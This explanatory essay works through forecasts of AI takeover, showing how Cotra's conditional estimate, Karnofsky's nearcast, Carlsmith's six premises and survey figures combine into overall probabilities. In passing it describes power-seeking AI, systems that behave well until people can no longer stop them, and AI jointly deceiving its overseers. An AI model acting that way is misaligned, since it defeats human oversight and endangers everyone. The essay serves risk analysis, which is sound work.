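| 70% | 42% | 3% | 45% |

Two people could agree completely about Cotra's argument, yet one could put the overall probability of AI takeover at 12.5% and the other at 45% because they disagree about what developers will do.

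The post narrows the overall probability of takeover less than the table suggests. Cotra claimed only that takeover is more likely than not under the baseline, so the overall probability is more than half the chance that the baseline holds. If that chance is 30%, the overall probability is above 15%. There is no useful upper limit, because the post doesn't estimate the risk in the other 70% of cases. Even someone who puts the risk under the baseline at 60% could end up with an overall probability anywhere from 18% to 88%.

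The less likely the baseline is, the more the forecast depends on the risk outside it. If the baseline has a 5% chance, and the risk is 60% under it and 10% outside it, the total risk is 12.5%, and about three quarters of that comes from outside the baseline. A forecaster in December 2026 might be in roughly this position if they think the leading developers have moved past a naive safety effort and no careless rival will overtake them. Raising the risk outside the baseline to 40% would lift the total to 41%. Raising the risk under the baseline to 90% instead would lift it only to 14%.

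The cases outside the baseline differ from each other. Developers might all stop below the dangerous level, they might continue with strong countermeasures, or HFDT might stop working and another method might produce powerful AI later. It is easier to estimate the risk in each case and take a weighted average. For example, if half of these cases carry a risk of 2% and half carry a risk of 18%, the average is 10%.

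### When the assumptions go together

If the baseline's three assumptions are independent, its probability is the product of theirs. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that racing has a 50% chance, HFDT has a 50% chance of scaling far enough, and a naive safety effort has a 40% chance. The baseline would then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%.

Racing and a naive effort probably aren't independent, since racing helps the least cautious developers pull ahead. Suppose the chance of a naive effort is 80% if developers race and zero if they don't. The overall chance of a naive effort is still 40%, as before, but the baseline's probability doubles to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If the risk of takeover is 60% under the baseline and 10% otherwise, the overall risk rises from 15% to 20%.

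Scaling could also make the other assumptions more likely. If a simple training method keeps working, more companies can afford to compete, and each has less room for caution. In the extreme case where the other two assumptions hold whenever safety effort is naive, the baseline has a 40% chance and the overall risk is 30%. But scaling could instead make the other assumptions less likely, because a method that scales well may produce frightening incidents that make companies more careful, as OpenAI became after the Hugging Face attack. Multiplying the three separate estimates would then overstate the baseline's probability.

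### Karnofsky's nearcast

Karnofsky relaxed Cotra's assumptions in a nearcast, his term for a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He took the name from FiveThirtyEight's nowcasting, which projected who would win an election if people voted today. That is easier than projecting who will win on election day.

Karnofsky hoped a nearcast would give people something definite to modify as they learned more. It also concentrates on the cases where transformative AI comes early, when people would have the least time to work out what to do. If analysts repeated the exercise every few years, they could see how their advice changed. Karnofsky admitted that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look pretty silly in some respects afterwards.

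His nearcast keeps Magma, HFDT and models whose inner workings nobody understands well. But Magma's leaders now have good reason to believe that they could build transformative AI within about a year, and Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system in the meantime. This could be because Magma has a large lead or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is.

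Magma may still be racing by Cotra's definition, since it eventually builds the dangerous system. But its safety effort changes, because it now has the time and desire to go beyond the basic measures.

A window of 6 to 24 months looks generous given how close together the leading American companies were in late 2026. In their commentary on the nearcast, Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland also questioned whether a window of this length was likely. Magma could have more than two years if developers manage to cooperate, or less than six months if they compete and spy on each other. If the times in between are unlikely, a forecaster can't treat the nearcast as the typical case outside the baseline, and needs at least two estimates, one for a window under six months and one for a window over two years.

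### What Siegmann and Lifland forecast for Magma

Siegmann and Lifland each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. They also estimated how much the amount of work on AI risk matters.

| | Siegmann | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma avoids catastrophe | 56% (42–78%) | 25% (10–50%) |
| Relative increase in risk if half the field disappeared | 0.4% (0.1–2%) | 3% (0.5–10%) |

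The ranges show where each author was 90% sure their own forecast would end up after a few more months of full-time thought.

Siegmann's calculation has the same form as the formula for takeover. She gave AI a 10–60% chance of doing what people intend without months of extra work. If it didn't, Magma had a 50% chance of having advanced AI assistants to help fix the problem. Its chance of fixing the problem was 50–90% with them and 10% without them. At the midpoint of each range, the chance of fixing the problem is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40, or 61%. Her 56% came from software that draws values from each full range.

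This calculation includes something close to Cotra's baseline. Without the extra work, the risk at the midpoints would be 65%, and the work lowers it to 39%. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that AI which does what people intend is enough to avoid catastrophe, but was not sure this was true.

Lifland was more pessimistic because he was over 95% confident that Magma would eventually need something harder to build, an AI with values good enough for people to hand it full control of the future. He doubted that Magma could keep the world safe for very many years while it worked on this, and he gave only a 10% chance of success through unforeseen conceptual or theoretical insights. Karnofsky had not given a figure for the scenario, but Lifland guessed that he was at about 50%. Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of a takeover below 10% or above 90%.

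For the second row of the table, Siegmann and Lifland estimated what share of the remaining chance of safety would be lost if half the talent in the field disappeared. If the risk rose from 20% to 25%, for example, the chance of safety would fall from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%. Lifland's 3% therefore means that the risk would rise from 75% to 75.75%, and Siegmann's 0.4% means a rise from 44% to about 44.2%. Lifland explained that much of the variation came from how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Halving the number of people working on AI risk is a much smaller change than removing everything Magma does beyond the baseline, so these estimates don't show that countermeasures are nearly useless.

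Lifland's 75% is for a fairly cautious developer with time to spare, but it is well above the "more likely than not" that Cotra gave for a naive one. Lifland's own views are consistent, because he suggested he might be significantly more pessimistic about a developer without those advantages. But if a forecaster uses Cotra's claim, read as 55%, as the risk from a naive developer and Lifland's 75% as the risk from a cautious one, the formula implies that safety work makes catastrophe more likely, which neither of them believes. Both risks have to come from the same person, or at least from people who agree about how hard the problem is.

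### Karnofsky's case for luck

In 2023 Karnofsky considered a less promising future, in which the research field and community concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He still saw a nontrivial chance (something like more than 10%) of avoiding takeover, and called this "success without dignity". He thought successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, usually look like a mess from close up.

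His case for optimism began with AI at around human level, which he thought might be easy to align but could also be fiendishly hard. If it was easy, safe systems could soon greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could do safety research, gather evidence of danger and help governments set and enforce standards.

This future differs from Cotra's baseline because companies might still try several measures that the baseline leaves out. They could train AI watchdogs to argue that other systems are dangerous, or train models on their own internal states. Karnofsky thought companies might also invest in careful supervision for ordinary commercial reasons. A chance of success just above 10% is consistent with a takeover risk of nearly 90%, so the argument doesn't rebut Cotra's.

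One of Karnofsky's reasons has weakened. In early 2023, he found it reassuring that the most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and the o3 experiments suggest that it did.

Karnofsky also listed the three objections he heard most often:

- AI might quickly become far more powerful than the people supervising it.
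- Even human-level ability might bring ambitious, unintended goals with it.
- A few dangerous systems might be able to cause a catastrophe although safe ones greatly outnumber them.

He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right. If each has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%, so objections that each seem unlikely to be right can together make success unlikely. If the three tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that all are wrong is higher, up to 60%.

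### Shah's question about extra help

Some people start from a baseline other than a world with only basic safety measures. Before Cotra wrote her post, AI Impacts interviewed the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the conversation in a newsletter. Shah thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

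Without the longtermists, a great deal of prevention would still happen. Shah expected ordinary machine learning researchers to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. He was also less worried than most researchers about racing, because going a little faster gains a developer a little more influence but adds a little to the risk of extinction, which he considered a bad trade for everyone. His 10% risk is therefore closer to the second half of the formula than to Cotra's conditional, and both figures could be right.

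Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump instead of gradually, though with far less confidence than his other estimates. To keep his total risk at 10%, he could have given a jump a probability of at most 0.10/0.70, or about 14%, even if gradual progress carried no risk. Somebody who accepted everything else Shah said but gave a jump a 50% chance would put the total risk at 35% or more.

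The same newsletter covers an interview with Paul Christiano, who estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10% and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5%. Forecasters rarely give figures both with and without extra effort, as he did. His figures measure lost expected value, which is different from the probability of takeover. For example, a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half of the future's value both reduce its expected value by 10%.

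### Carlsmith's six premises

A third way to begin is to estimate the unconditional probability directly, in steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He then assigned a probability to each of six premises about what would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

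1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
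6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, two months before Cotra's post, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Unlike Cotra, Carlsmith included society's response in his forecast. He expected a good number of warning shots before any very harmful failure, and he thought people might respond with recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans. He noted that nuclear accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. These responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, if safe systems cost too much to compete, or if dangerous systems behaved well until people could no longer stop them. His probabilities for premises 4 and 5 account for both the responses and the ways they could fail.

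Carlsmith's numbers give very different answers depending on how much a reader takes for granted.

| Premises assumed true | Chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 1 and 2 | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 26% |
| 1 to 4 | 40% |

Someone who by late 2026 considers the first two premises nearly certain and keeps the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers should start from about 10%.

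Carlsmith's 26% is the closest figure to Cotra's conditional, but it still assumes that society tries to correct the problem. If, without any such attempt, premise 4 were 90% likely and premise 5 were 80% likely, the 26% would become 72%. These two probabilities are illustrative, but they show that Carlsmith could have accepted a conditional like Cotra's and kept his original 5%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the product too much. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for the premises. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each additional premise lowers the result. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point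 or two for this. As a partial check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

Lifland thought that this way of dividing up the problem could still bias people towards low estimates. Forecasters estimate whether a series of things will all go wrong, but they could also estimate whether humanity will reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took five achievements, each with a 90% chance given the others, humanity would get there only 59% of the time. Another reviewer made the opposite complaint, that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed, and thought the real danger depended on AI systems jointly deceiving people over a long period or on a sudden leap in ability. Multiplying premises can't settle this disagreement,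 because it is about the probabilities being multiplied.

### More recent estimates

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity remained reckless. This estimate is also conditional, but Karnofsky thought humanity was handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible, so for him the condition was close to the present situation. The implied risk is near the more than 50% chance of disaster that he gave in 2022 for a world without specific countermeasures, although "going well" may require more than avoiding a takeover.

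Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at everything they can do remotely. A date like this helps estimate only one part of the formula, how soon the scaling assumption could come true.

A survey at an AI safety summit asked for the unconditional probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. About 60 people answered, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. These figures already include each person's guesses about racing and countermeasures. But the respondents cared enough about the subject to attend such a meeting, and Carlsmith had worried about the same problem in his own case, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

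### Common errors in converting the forecast

The simplest error is to quote the conditional as if it were the forecast. This became a more public problem in September 2026, when a researcher's post about resigning from Anthropic spread widely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction, and figures of 10%, 20% or far more alarmed many of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that such a figure, which researchers call "p(doom)", is a best guess and that no scientific method can determine the odds. People also use the term differently, some for the chance of catastrophe this century and others for the chance once superintelligent AI exists. One commenter on Christiano's later estimates suggested always giving a separate figure for a world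 in which governance fails, and put their own at 95% or more.

Other forecasters multiply by the chance of the baseline but leave out the risk of takeover if developers do more than the minimum. In the illustration with a 30% chance of the baseline, this gives 18% instead of 25%.

A forecaster can also easily count a countermeasure twice. Suppose they learn that companies now monitor their models closely, and they lower the chance that the baseline holds from 70% to 30%. They then cut the risk under the baseline from 60% to 40% because monitoring makes takeover harder. If the risk outside the baseline is 10%, the total comes to 19%. But the baseline is by definition a world without that monitoring, so the risk under it should have stayed at 60%, for a total of 25%. Someone who lowers Carlsmith's 5% because people would surely respond to warning signs makes the same mistake, since his estimate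 already allows for that response.

Dividing one forecast by another can give a misleading ratio if the two have different conditions. One group of experienced forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if somebody develops AGI by 2070. They also put the unconditional chance of such a catastrophe through AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A newsletter divided 25% by 38% and reported that takeover made up about two thirds of the risk. A reader pointed out that the 25% also covered futures in which nobody builds such AI. The group gave such AI an 81% chance, so the risk of takeover if it arrives was 0.25/0.81, or about 31%, which is about 82% of the 38% total. The newsletter corrected its figure to four fifths.

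People can mean different things by the condition in different conversations. Cotra described a panel in New York where a moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten or so panelists said yes. Later, eight said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them about the apparent conflict, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI, which by some accounts had already been met. A panelist who used the weaker definition could give the scaling assumption a probability near 100% and still not expect any model capable of defeating humanity.
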